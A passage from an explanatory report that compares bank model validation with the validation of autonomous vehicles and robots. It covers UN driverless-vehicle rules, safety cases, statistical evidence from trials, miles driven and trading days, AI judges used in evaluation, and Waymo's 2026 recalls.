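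Vehicle regulators also require evidence about the simulator itself. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria, and must have audited safety management systems that cover a driving system's whole life. They must also test on tracks and real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

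The rules for autonomous vehicles call for a safety case rather than a single pass mark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, based on evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs also covers the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to drive. This domain is close to a validated range, but it is part of the case for approval, whereas a US bank can choose whether to define a validated range.

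The bank guidance goes further on independence and shared errors. A bank's inventory can show that six agents depend on the same faulty simulation, whereas a credibility grade describes the evidence for only one simulation. Banks are also supposed to subject their models to effective challenge, and the Federal Reserve's 2026 text still lists misaligned incentives between developers and validators as a possible conflict of interest. An independent expert trying to make the policy fail is a stronger check than an audit of a carmaker's safety procedures, although the UN guidance also provides for confirmatory testing. Banks are not clearly ahead of carmakers on monitoring, because the UN rules require it after vehicles go into service.

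### The settings compared

The table shows what would happen to the bank regime if developers of robots and cars adopted it.

| Finance | Robots and cars | Effect on the bank regime there |
|---|---|---|
| Market behaviour changes over time | Physics stays the same, but roads and tasks change | Scheduled revalidation matters less for a robot arm than for a car |
| Other traders adapt, sometimes to exploit the agent | Objects don't adapt; drivers and pedestrians may | Old test results remain useful for longer, but cars still need monitoring |
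| The agent's trades move prices | Movements change the scene, but a robot can repeat a trial | Outcomes analysis before use is stronger for robots; replayed traffic is weak evidence for cars |
| Profit is small beside daily noise | Success is often visible in a single attempt | Outcomes analysis takes hours instead of years |
| No physical law sets how prices move | Objects can't vanish and cars can't stop instantly | The review of conceptual soundness has firmer tests |
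| Results arrive daily in money | Someone has to judge success, and harm has no single unit | Outcomes analysis is weaker, and an automated judge needs its own validation |
| Limits can reduce losses and capital can cover them | Money can't undo an injury | Exceptions that allow use before validation are harder to justify |
| The bank can usually close a position | An arm can often just stop; a car needs a safe place to stop | Stop rules work well for arms but less well for cars |
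| A classical hedge is available | Many complex tasks have no tested classical controller | The fallback is weaker, so a separate safety layer matters more |

Results in finance are much noisier than in robotics. Suppose a new policy raises a robot's success rate from 40% to 60%. With 48 trials of each version, that gap is two standard errors. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. At that rate, the 96 trials would take about four hours. A trading strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years of returns to reach two standard errors.

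Validators can use physical laws to check a learned simulator's output, even if nothing forces the simulator to obey them. For example, they can reject a generated video in which an object appears from nowhere. Finance has a few comparable rules, such as the absence of riskless profit, but they don't determine how often the market crashes.

Judging robot videos is also harder than reading a profit figure. Zhang and colleagues had two AI models label each run a success or a failure. The models agreed 90.1% of the time, and a human expert settled the rest. Waymo uses a separate AI critic to find bad driving, partly so that the driving system doesn't evaluate itself. A bank validator checking such a company would need to list the critic separately in the model inventory, because an error in the critic could hide faults in every policy it scores.

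Finance's safeguards have limits too. Capital allowed JPMorgan to absorb the London Whale's losses, but Knight Capital needed emergency funding within days of its failure. A hedging agent is also harder to make safe than a robot arm at a workbench in one respect, because a hedging desk can't simply stop trading.

### Is finance simply harder?

Validation is harder in finance than in other fields if the question is whether an agent makes money, but not necessarily if the question is how often something goes badly wrong. US roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, Waymo's 200 million driverless miles would produce 2.4 deaths on average, with about a 9% chance of none. A trading desk with a correct 99% value-at-risk model expects losses to exceed the model's estimate on 2.5 days a year. One year of trading therefore provides about as much statistical evidence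 on a desk's worst 1% of days as all of Waymo's driverless miles provide on fatal crashes.

A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than the national average. A major software change would weaken the evidence from earlier miles. City streets also differ from the average US road, so a fair comparison would need local figures. Minor collisions are more common, so they provide evidence sooner, much as a bank can count losses at the 95% level, but they may have different causes from fatal ones.

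A hedging agent in a liquid market is also easier to test on old data than a driving policy is. Small trades hardly affect prices, so a bank can run a new agent on data from the autumn of 2008 and get a fairly realistic result. A carmaker can't do the same with a recorded collision, because the other driver would have reacted differently if the new policy had braked earlier. A simulator has to supply that reaction.

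A carmaker can get more evidence by putting more cars on the road, because those cars meet different streets, weather and drivers. A bank has only one history of the S&P 500 to learn from, and adding more desks in the same market during the same crash provides little new information. Simulators of market-wide crashes may therefore be harder to validate than driving simulators.

A company with a large fleet and extensive simulation can still miss fairly ordinary problems. According to DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars in May 2026 because some could not avoid flooded roads, and 3,871 in late June because some might enter closed construction zones at speed. Waymo's February announcement had included a simulated flooded street, but being able to simulate a flood evidently did not ensure that every car would avoid one. DoNews cautions against simply blaming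 the world model, since a car may fail to recognise a closure, or may see it and give priority to another risk.
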